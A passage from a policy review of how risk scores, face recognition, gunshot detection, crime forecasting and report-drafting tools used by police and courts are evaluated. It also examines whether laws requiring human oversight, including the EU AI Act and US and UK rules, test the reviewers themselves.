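| People flagged as high risk | 600 | 250 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 360 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| False positives, as a share of those who do not reoffend | 240 of 500 (48%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Missed reoffenders, as a share of those who reoffend | 140 of 500 (28%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A flag means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group, as Northpointe would want. But a person in Group A who would have stayed out of trouble is more than three times as likely to get a flag, which was ProPublica's complaint. The arithmetic forces this. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the share of reoffenders missed, then

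FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different reoffending rates (*p*) and the tool makes some errors, its positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) cannot all be equal across the groups. For example, lowering Group A's FPR to 14% while keeping its PPV at 60% would mean that the tool flags only 21% of Group A's reoffenders.

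Choosing between predictive parity and error rates is a question of values. Predictive parity concerns how often flagged defendants reoffend, which is what a judge wants to know, while error rates include the chance that a defendant who would not have reoffended is flagged anyway, which matters more to that defendant. The reviews mostly assess predictive parity. Desmarais and colleagues found broadly similar performance across racial groups, with three comparisons notably worse for defendants of colour, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this finding is based on predictive parity and that error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

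The argument also assumes that the two groups' measured reoffending rates are accurate. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in *p* comes from policing, and equal predictive value means only that the score predicts arrests equally well for both groups. Neither side could settle this with arrest data. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a partial check. The test compares how well a score predicts acceptable outcomes, such as rearrest, with how well it predicts something it should not predict, such as race. The score passes only if its errors are clearly larger for race than for every acceptable outcome. In a trial on university admissions, a model passed for gender but not for race. Failing the test is inconclusive, and passing it would not show that arrests are a fair measure of crime.

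Desmarais and colleagues object, fairly, that critics have based a case against risk scores in general on one instrument in one county. Academics have also published rebuttals of ProPublica's analysis, but they could do so only because ProPublica had released its data. Outside researchers have now studied COMPAS so much that Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) chose it as a case study in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*. That paper is largely about British policing, where they found little independent public evidence.

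Researchers can test COMPAS scores without knowing Northpointe's formula. ProPublica needed only the scores and what happened afterwards. Researchers still disagree about what is inside COMPAS. Kent and colleagues say it uses machine learning, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reconstructions that look like an ordinary linear model.

### OASys and its data

The Ministry of Justice has published some of the OASys algorithms in a spreadsheet, according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. But Hamilton and Ugwudike wrote in July 2023 that the ministry had for more than two decades withheld the data outside scientists would need to test the predictions. They knew of no independent evaluation, and they had no data linking OASys scores to the decisions that courts and prisons made with them.

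The ministry told Fazel, Burghart and colleagues that "appropriate bodies" had reviewed the system externally, and that access was complicated because the records are sensitive. Craik and colleagues thank external reviewers, but reviewing a ministry's report is different from analysing its data. Howard, whom Fazel, Burghart and colleagues list as the author of OASys, wrote or co-wrote both validations they found and is also an author of the 2024 one.

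The Ministry of Justice also promised to release a dataset within 12 months, and roughly met that deadline. It released the *MoJ Data First Offender Assessment dataset* (2024) on 8 August 2024. The dataset covers assessments from January 2011 to December 2023 and has more than 1,100 variables, including ethnicity and risk scores, according to ADR UK's *New assessment data to give insights into complex needs of offenders* (2024). Researchers can link it to court, prison and probation records. In principle, an outsider could now analyse OASys scores as ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores, and perhaps also study the decisions that followed.

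Outside researchers can therefore now get access, but with conditions. They need accreditation and the ministry's approval for their project, and they work in a secure environment that controls what they take out. Checks that protect people's identities are sensible and do not compromise independence, but it would compromise independence if the ministry could turn down projects that might embarrass it.

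Outside researchers do not yet seem to have published a validation of OASys using these data. The Ministry of Justice's *Data First Research Bulletin* (2025) gives one example of what the dataset had made possible, the ministry's own study of repeat offending by children and young people.

In *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending*, Dickson, Short and colleagues (2026) are testing a different tool, OxRec, on people released from prison in England, and plan to report both ranking and calibration. Their project began in October 2024 and they had data by January 2025, which suggests that getting data need not take years. Fazel, who helped to develop OxRec, is a co-author, so this study would fail the test of independence that he and his colleagues applied to other studies.

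The ministry plans to replace OASys, so outside evaluators may finish their first proper validation just as the tool goes out of use.

### Local revalidation

A score that works in one place may fail in another. The people may differ, or the police may make more arrests for the same behaviour, which changes the recorded reoffending rate and makes the score less well calibrated even if it still ranks people equally well. Judges' detention decisions also affect validation results. If a county detains nearly everybody with a high score, a validation study there will include mostly low scorers, who are hard to tell apart, and the AUC will probably fall although the tool has not changed.

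Hamilton and Ugwudike report that in *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the prison system's use of risk tools on Indigenous prisoners because nobody had shown that the tools were accurate for them. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues advise any jurisdiction adopting a score to commission an independent validation as part of introducing it. The 2025 studies of the PSA in McLean and Pennington counties validated the score locally, though it was already in use by then.

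Scores also need retesting because patterns of offending change. Craik and colleagues found that the score for contact sexual offences ranked people less well than earlier research had reported. The Ministry of Justice published a second paper on the likely causes, along with a list of policy changes. This is how revalidation should work, except for the delay. The people in the study were on probation in 2018, but the results came out in 2024, and probation staff kept using a score that understated the risk in the meantime.

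Small counties can struggle to gather enough cases for a validation study. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues cite a guideline that a validation needs at least 100 people who reoffend. If 20% reoffend, that means following 500 people. According to the R Street Institute (2023), the original study of Ohio's pretrial tool had 452 cases and did not look at missed court dates or separate violent crime from other crime. For a serious violent offence that 2% of people commit, a county would need 5,000 cases, more than the 4,570 in Pennington County's study. Counties can pool their cases to reach that number, but the pooled average may hide a county where the score barely separates people by risk, as happened with the PSA in Dane County.

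## Performance tests and audits of police technology

Testers of face recognition can know the right answers in advance because they choose whose photographs go into the system, whereas researchers validating a risk score have to wait months or years to learn who reoffends. British police and the Home Office have paid for several careful tests of face recognition. The National Physical Laboratory ran most of them, but its tests did not include the officers who look at the results.

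### Searching the Police National Database

UK forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The tool scores each photograph for its similarity to the still that police submit. It can list the highest-scoring photographs, however low their scores, or only those that score above a *threshold*.

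The *true match rate* is the share of searches that return the right person when he is in the database. The *false match rate* is the share that return somebody when the right person is not in the database. A higher threshold lowers both rates. A larger database raises the false match rate because it contains more strangers who look like the person in the still.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's algorithm for the Home Office and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It mixed a custody-style picture of each volunteer with about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches with the right picture present and 3,914 with it absent.

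With no threshold, the right picture came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows what happened when the testers applied one.

| Threshold | True match rate | False match rate | False match rate, Black women | False match rate, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
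| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Black women would be wrongly listed about a hundred times as often as white women at 0.80 and only five times as often at 0.70, yet far more Black women would be wrongly listed at 0.70. The ratio alone is therefore a bad guide to harm. Race alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the rate for Black men at 0.80 was 0.4%.

A false match mostly harms somebody in the database, who may be wrongly suspected of a crime. The testers estimated who these people would be if searches followed the ethnic and gender mix of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates, although they account for about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. The testers point out that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias.

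Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to say which threshold police use. But the Home Office has said that the tool finds the true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. Based on the table, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, but not with 0.85.

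Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report that the council ordered a higher threshold, which cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council soon reversed the change.

That fall is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's results, in which raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches. Most of the results that police lost may have been wrong, or real stills may be so much worse than the test photographs that even true matches score low. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, which few shop cameras will capture. Forces could have found out which explanation was correct if they had recorded how many candidates officers confirmed at each threshold and how many of those proved right.

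The size of the database is another reason for caution. The real database holds about 19 million photographs, roughly 100 times as many as the 180,000 in the test. The laboratory's rule of thumb for live systems is that, while false matches are rare, their rate rises in proportion to the number of photographs. If that rule held at this scale, the 0.2% false match rate at 0.85 would become roughly 20%. This estimate is crude because the real database has a different mix of people, but the near-zero rate in the test is still weak evidence of how the system would perform on the real database.

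### The officer who checks the candidates

The testers wrote that "operator adjudication" was beyond their scope. The Home Office nevertheless responded to the finding of bias by saying that a trained user and an investigating officer must visually assess every potential match, and that these safeguards protect the public from the bias. It cited no measurement of how often these reviewers reject a wrong candidate, although researchers can study face matching in a laboratory.

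The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look at how forces use the tool. HMICFRS found in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. Biometric Update reports in *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting. The Home Office separately surveyed 779 users of the database, about 13% of those eligible, and nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

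Police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their facial recognition searches. Only two in England and Wales audited the correct number, and 22 sent in no return or an incomplete one, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Inspectors also found a small number of cases where officers relied too heavily on the tool. This is the best evidence so far on the human check for these searches, and it is worrying. But it doesn't show how often officers catch wrong matches, because they may accept or reject one whether or not they follow every step.

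The laboratory may also be less independent than it appears. It neither built nor uses the tool, and it published a damaging result, but the public report came out in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, had not been told either, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). If the Home Office could choose when the report was published, it may also have been able to withhold it.

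The laboratory has also tested the replacement algorithm that the Home Office has bought from Idemia. The department says police can use it at settings with no significant demographic variation. That should leave officers fewer errors to catch, but it won't show whether they catch those that remain.

### Live face recognition

Live facial recognition systems scan a crowd and alert officers when a passing face resembles somebody on a *watchlist*, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The false match rate here is the share of passers-by not on the list who trigger an alert.

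With Home Office funding, the National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NEC's live facial recognition system for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. It later reused the footage to test a product from another company, Corsight. Volunteers had walked among the public past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, making about 4,000 passes in total. The testers ran the footage against a watchlist of 180,000 photographs and scaled the results down to more realistic list sizes.

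The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that the tool recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, about 1 in 5,700 passers-by who were not on it would trigger a false alert.

At that rate, the roughly 35,000 people who passed the cameras on one of the test days in Oxford Street would trigger about six false alerts. If 20 wanted people were among them, the tool would find about 18, and a quarter of all alerts would be false. A list a tenth as long would cut the false alerts to fewer than one, though it would probably also find fewer wanted people.

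The testers judged the tool equitable at a threshold of 55 because differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only three volunteers triggered false alerts at that threshold, two of them Black and one Asian, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference. At 50, ten volunteers triggered false alerts and the difference was significant. Black women's expected false match rate at 50 with a list of 18,000 photographs was 0.27%, above the 0.1% ceiling that national police guidance suggests. The testers therefore called the tool inequitable at 50 with that list, but equitable at 50 with a list of 1,800. Their verdict on one configuration doesn't apply to the product in general.

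Police have not always respected this limit. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, Essex Police planned to set its Corsight system to "0.6 or above", a figure that came from the tests of NEC's product (Biometric Update, *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had already warned MPs that the NEC results were a snapshot of one version of one system (Biometric Update, *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*).

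Essex then commissioned its own field test. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working police vans in Chelmsford. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the system identified only about half of those on the watchlist and that false alerts were extremely rare. The same company's software had identified 89% in the laboratory's test. The laboratory's volunteers walked past on bright days and were told not to look down at their phones, which may explain some of the gap. A force deciding whether the vans are worth the money should give more weight to the Chelmsford figure.

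The Cambridge researchers also found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. In the laboratory's test it recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the difference was not statistically significant. Together the two studies are stronger evidence than either alone, although the schedule may explain part of the laboratory's gap, because more Black volunteers attended on the day when recognition was best for everybody.

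Essex Police had paused its deployments after the Cambridge results. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force announces that 55 gives an equitable response "with no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes". Its own assessment looked at what happened after an alert, including interventions and arrests. The Cambridge finding was about who triggers an alert, which an assessment that starts from alerts could easily miss.

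Records from real deployments also don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. Only a test with planted volunteers can count them. The records are more useful for measuring false alerts, because real crowds provide far more data than 401 volunteers can. In 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts were correct, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology.

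The laboratory tests used to choose the threshold measured only what the software did. They did not include the officers, just as they did not include the database. Researchers have watched officers respond to live alerts, but only elsewhere.

### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection tool, uses acoustic sensors to locate loud bangs. Software classifies the sound, and a company employee listens to the recording before the company alerts the police, who send officers to the scene.

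Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Police records showed evidence of a gun-related crime for 9.1% of them. The inspectors also found that some officers, even when not responding to a particular alert, cited the frequency of alerts in a neighbourhood as part of their reason for stopping or searching somebody there.

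New York's auditors checked how many alerts officers confirmed as shootings. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 as shootings, or 13%. They judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. Even in the best month the auditors examined, officers confirmed only 20% of alerts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

ShotSpotter replied that the auditors had used the wrong metrics. It has a point, because an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily a false one. For example, someone may fire from a moving car, leave no casings and hit nobody. The inspectors in Chicago could also count an illegal gun found at the scene, so the 9% and the 13% measure different things. Both percentages show how often sending a patrol car turned up evidence, which is reasonable for a city paying for the patrol car to ask, but they don't show how accurate the alerts were.

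ShotSpotter has advertised 97% accuracy, and Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy it hired, endorsed the figure. The calculation relies on police customers to report mistakes, so an alert that turns up nothing counts as correct unless someone complains. Most of New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts could therefore count as correct, even though they could count as failures under the comptroller's method.

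ShotSpotter met the performance targets in its New York contract, but these focused on avoiding missed gunfire, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. A vendor can meet such targets while sending many false alerts for sounds such as fireworks. The auditors recommended standards that also take unconfirmed alerts into account. The police department neither agreed nor disagreed with that recommendation, but it rejected their advice not to renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation (New York City Comptroller, 2024).

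Every alert in these audits had already passed the vendor's human listener, so the 13% describes the software and the listener together. To judge the listener separately, an auditor would need the sounds she rejected as well as the ones she let through. It would be better still to fire test shots at known times and places, mixed with fireworks, much as the laboratory sent volunteers past its cameras.

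### Crime forecasting

Crime forecasts are harder to test, because a patrol sent to a forecast location may prevent the crime that would have proved the forecast right. Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing crime levels with and without the forecasts.

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) compared an algorithm's crime forecasts with those of crime analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. In Los Angeles, the researchers randomly chose each day whether officers would get a map from the algorithm or from an analyst, and the officers did not know which they had. The paper reports that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did across the two sites. Patrols using its maps cut crime by an average of 7.4%, while the analysts' maps had no significant effect. This is the strongest published result for forecasting,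 and the design is good, but the evaluation was not independent because the research team included founders of PredPol, the company that sold the algorithm.

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014), an independent study by RAND, compared police districts in Shreveport, Louisiana, that used crime forecasts with districts that did not. It found no significant reduction in property crime. However, commanders had not carried out the plan consistently and the trial was small, so the study could have missed a real benefit. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded the study.

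The institute also funded a trial in Philadelphia that varied what officers did with the forecasts. In some districts a marked car patrolled the forecast areas, in others an unmarked car did, and in others officers were told about the forecasts and used their own judgment. *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) estimated that marked cars reduced property crime in those areas by 31%, but so few crimes occurred there that the result was not statistically significant. Telling officers about the forecasts had no meaningful effect.

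The comparison between sending marked cars and only making officers aware of the forecast examines officers' responses more directly than most police studies do. It suggests that a forecast may be wasted if officers are left to decide how to respond. But the researchers did not measure whether officers ignored the bad forecasts and followed the good ones. A drop in crime under marked cars also does not show that the software chose the places well, since a visible patrol might have worked just as well at locations an analyst picked.

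*Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023), an investigation by journalists for The Markup, examined 23,631 forecasts from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied by PredPol (later renamed Geolitica). Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under 0.5%, succeeded, meaning that somebody reported a crime of the predicted type in the predicted place during the predicted period. The journalists looked at places that police had not patrolled, so patrols can't have made many correct forecasts look wrong by deterring the crime.

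A success rate that low has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose a city has 700 such locations and one burglary per shift. A random guess would be right once in 700 tries, or 0.14% of the time, so a tool with a rate of 0.4% would be almost three times as good as chance. It would also send patrols to 250 places for every burglary it predicted correctly. Both could be true of Plainfield, and the number of patrols matters more to a police chief than the improvement over chance.

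A Plainfield captain told the journalists that his department had rarely, if ever, used the forecasts. In a sense, the officers overrode nearly all of them. As with the commissioners in Dane County, this doesn't show whether they could tell a good forecast from a bad one.

### Report and statement drafting

Studies of drafting tools have mostly measured time. The 2025 evaluation of Hertfordshire's witness statement pilot, by Open University researchers, found no time savings.

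American results are similar. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, found that AI assistance did not significantly change how long a report took. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also tried drafting software but decided against adopting it after it did not save the time they had hoped for.

One possible reason is that checking a draft takes time. If so, the disappointing result may be a good sign for oversight, because the quickest way to save time with these tools is to sign whatever they produce. A study that measures only time can't show how carefully officers checked the drafts, since a poor tool or a slow computer could also explain the result. A department that reported large time savings would also need to show that its officers were still reading the drafts.

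Measuring quality is harder. In November 2025 a Northumbria University project, the Home Office and the police chiefs' council brought police, officials, companies and academics together to discuss how to evaluate language models. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, describes the problems they ran into.

Transcripts can be checked against the recording. The usual measure, word error rate, is the percentage of words that a transcript gets wrong. Suppose a 200-word interview contains the sentence "I did not hit him", and the tool drops only the word "not". Its error rate is 0.5%. Another tool drops only ten "ums" and has an error rate of 5%, although its errors are harmless and the first tool's error could help to convict somebody. Ogbonna and colleagues therefore want experts to review how serious the errors are.

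Summaries have no single correct version to test against, because readers want different things from them. Software can score a summary by how closely its wording matches one that a person wrote, but this rewards similarity to that person's choices. It can also give a high score to a summary that gets the suspect's name wrong, if nearly all the other words match.

Evaluators can check whether each statement in a summary matches the case file, because that question has a right answer. Deciding what the summary should have included takes judgment, though experts could agree on a list of essential facts before seeing any output. Participants in the workshop preferred time-stamped bullet points to polished narratives, partly because an officer can trace each point to its place in the footage. That preference seems right, and bullet points would also make summaries easier to evaluate.

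*Axon's Draft One Is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that Draft One, Axon's tool for writing police reports from body-camera audio, does not keep its original drafts. Without the draft, even a perfect measure of a report's quality would not show what the officer contributed. If a signed report says the wrong person held the knife, the tool may have made the mistake and the officer missed it, or the officer may have introduced it while editing. If the report is accurate, the officer may have corrected the draft, or the draft may have been right all along.

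An auditor who has the draft, the recording and the signed report can calculate the share of false statements that officers caught. If drafts contained 20 false statements and officers removed 15, their detection rate was 75%. Without the drafts, no later audit can recover either number. Keeping the drafts would cost little, but defence lawyers could ask about them, which may be why a vendor or a police department would prefer not to keep them.

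### The human step in each study

| Tool | Evaluator | Outcome measured | Human review tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search, Police National Database | National Physical Laboratory, for the Home Office | True and false matches by threshold and group | No |
| Face search, police practice | HMICFRS, at the Home Office's request | Training, policies and use | Inspected, but with no detection rate |
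| Live face recognition, Corsight | National Physical Laboratory, for national police bodies | True and false alerts by threshold and group | No |
| Live face recognition, Essex | University of Cambridge, for Essex Police | True and false alerts in the street | Not in the reported results |
| Gunshot detection, Chicago | City inspector general | Alerts with evidence of a gun-related crime | Not separately from the software |
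| Gunshot detection, New York | New York City Comptroller | Alerts that officers confirmed as shootings | Not separately from the software |
| Crime forecasts, Los Angeles and Kent | Researchers including the vendor's founders | Crimes predicted, and crime levels | No |
| Crime forecasts, Shreveport | RAND, with federal funding | Property crime | No |
| Crime forecasts, Philadelphia | Academics, with federal funding | Crime in forecast areas | Partly: officers' discretion, but not their response to errors |
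| Crime forecasts, Plainfield | The Markup | Forecasts followed by a matching crime report | No |
| Statement drafting, Hertfordshire | Open University | Call and report times | No |
| Report drafting, US patrol officers | Adams and colleagues | Time per report | No |
| Report drafting, Anchorage | Police department trial | Time saved | No |

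## Laws and policies that rely on human review

Many laws and policies let agencies use a tool only if a person checks it, but hardly any of the studies so far tested the person doing the checking. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight. He concluded that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can do the checking.

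### Green's survey

The 41 documents consist of 23 passed or proposed laws, 8 pieces of policy guidance and 10 texts about controversial American risk scores, including vendors' manuals and two court rulings. Green sorted them by the main principle each sets for the human role.

Twenty of the policies, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a separate EU directive has similar restrictions for the police. Another 14 stress that the human decision-maker keeps discretion. Northpointe, for example, told agencies to encourage staff to override COMPAS scores where appropriate. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, as in a Washington State law on facial recognition.

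Green deliberately included the ten texts on risk scores that were already being criticized, and the owners of those scores had good reason to stress discretion. Without these texts, the discretion group would shrink from 14 to 4, so the counts should not be read as representing policies worldwide.

Green argues that none of the three principles reliably protects people. A ban on solely automated decisions rarely affects criminal justice, where a person nearly always makes the final decision. An agency can also avoid the ban by having a clerk approve every output. Twelve of the laws let people ask for human review afterwards, but by then the decision may already have harmed them, and many won't know they can ask.

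Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the research Green reviews suggests that they accept wrong advice and reject good advice. He acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

None of the seven documents that call for meaningful human input defines it precisely. Together, they suggest that reviewers should understand the tool, consider other information and have the authority to disagree with the tool. Judges already have that authority, and Green cites evidence that they often use it to detain people who would be released if the judges followed the score. Explanations of how a tool reached its output can make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the output.

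Green's other main objection is that untested oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable and shifts the blame to the reviewer. An agency can promote a tool as better than its staff, then answer critics by pointing to the staff who check it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the system's vendors blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks that the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility, because they chose to put the system into use.

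Green also draws on an older argument about automation. An agency typically adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which Green considers harder than making the prediction themselves. This is probably true of predictions in general but not of every error. A judge who predicts reoffending less accurately than a risk score can still notice that the database has merged the records of two men with the same name.

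Green would require an agency, before using a tool, to justify it in writing and include evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Without that evidence, the agency could not use the tool, no matter who was checking it.

### Reasons for human review besides catching errors

Human review can be worth having even if it does not reduce errors. Green cites Binns, who argued in 2020 that individual justice needs human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. For example, a points table counts a missed court date whatever the reason, but a judge at a bail hearing can consider the defendant's explanation that he was in hospital.

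A reviewer also gives the defence somebody to question. If an officer signs a report, a lawyer can ask him in court how he knows who threw the first punch. Dignity matters too, since people in studies that Green cites found it dehumanizing to have an algorithm evaluate them. Some dispute that these reasons justify a general right to a human decision, and Green cites a paper by Huq for that view.

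These are good reasons to keep a judge in the courtroom even if her overrides make predictions slightly worse. A community may reasonably accept some extra errors in return for a real hearing. But these reasons don't support the Home Office's claim that officers protect the public from bias in face searches, because officers provide that protection only if they catch wrong matches.

Human review provides accountability and a fair hearing only under certain conditions. It is unfair to hold an officer responsible for an error he had no time or information to find. A hearing is worth little if what the defendant says never changes the judge's decision, and researchers could test whether it does. Green's demand for evidence is therefore strongest where an agency offers human review as a protection against a faulty tool.

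### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on what a reviewer must be able to do. They apply to tools the Act classes as high-risk, including many that police and courts use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these tools so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Reviewers must be able to understand the tool's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. *Article 26* requires the agency using the tool to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

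*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a preprint on contracts for AI systems, emphasises that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a person who can override the tool, not just someone who is present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies the ways people take part in running AI systems, contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR. It argues that somebody who monitors a tool and can step in may give better protection than somebody who merely takes part in each decision.

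A reviewer who can override outputs may still override the wrong ones. Under Article 14, reviewers should remain aware of automation bias, but an analyst who can explain the term could still accept every false face match she sees. The article sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must detect errors and no method for establishing that oversight is effective.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor might check compliance. One is a checklist covering whether the reviewer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. The other is an experiment in which reviewers work with the tool for a set time while researchers record whether the reviewers notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

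The checklist is inexpensive, but an agency could complete it without catching any errors. The experiment measures how well oversight works, but it requires research expertise, and the results may not apply in another setting. An agency might also have to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an agency can always justify its actions afterwards. European and international standards were still in development when they wrote.

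Much therefore depends on how assessors interpret the requirement. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements to methods of checking them. One method is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. An assessor could do this by watching an operator press the stop button, or by giving her 50 wrong outputs mixed with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones she rejects.

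Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each reviewer rejects 70% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, a wrong match will get past both 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But they are looking at the same two photographs, and a lookalike who fools one reviewer may well fool the other, so the figure could be as high as 30%. The second reviewer may also reject right matches that the first accepted. If each wrongly rejects 10% of right matches, again independently, the pair will confirm only 81% of them.

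Police may not have to follow this double-check rule, because it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An officer could therefore act on a match without a second check, even when a false match can lead to an arrest. Police who search recorded footage for a particular person must still get authorisation, normally beforehand or within 48 hours, and must document each use and submit annual reports. Those records would help an evaluator if they also showed which matches turned out to be wrong.

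An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as policing and the courts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that, until then, contracts are the only thing that might settle whether a human fallback is real. A police force could write a test of its reviewers into its contract with a vendor, but the Act does not require it to. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed directive that would have adapted civil procedure to problems of evidence about AI.

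### Federal agencies in the United States

In Memorandum M-25-21, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The office presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to identify suspects, forecast crime or assess people for bail, sentencing, parole or probation.

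A tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid these rules just by adding a reviewer, as it might under Article 22. It could still argue that the tool's output was one factor among several and therefore not a principal basis for the decision. A simple points table might also be exempt, because the definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules.

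Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must complete an impact assessment and test the tool in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review or appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using any tool that does not comply.

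The memorandum also requires periodic training and "assessment" of the people who operate a tool. The assessment requirement comes closer to a test of oversight than anything in Article 14. But the memorandum does not specify what the assessment should measure, so an agency could arguably comply either by measuring how often its analysts reject wrong face matches or by giving them a short quiz at the end of a training course.

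The memorandum requires an independent reviewer to examine the impact assessment, but this reviewer is someone inside the agency who did not help develop the tool, so the review would not count as an independent evaluation as defined earlier. The agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular tool, and small pilots are exempt. Agencies must generally publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, so outsiders can see where safeguards are missing. The memorandum does not cover county courts or city police forces, which use most of the American tools described so far.

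### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions after leaving the EU and has since reworded them. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In principle, an agency can't avoid the restrictions by having a clerk approve everything. But the definition doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer may miss before her involvement stops being meaningful.

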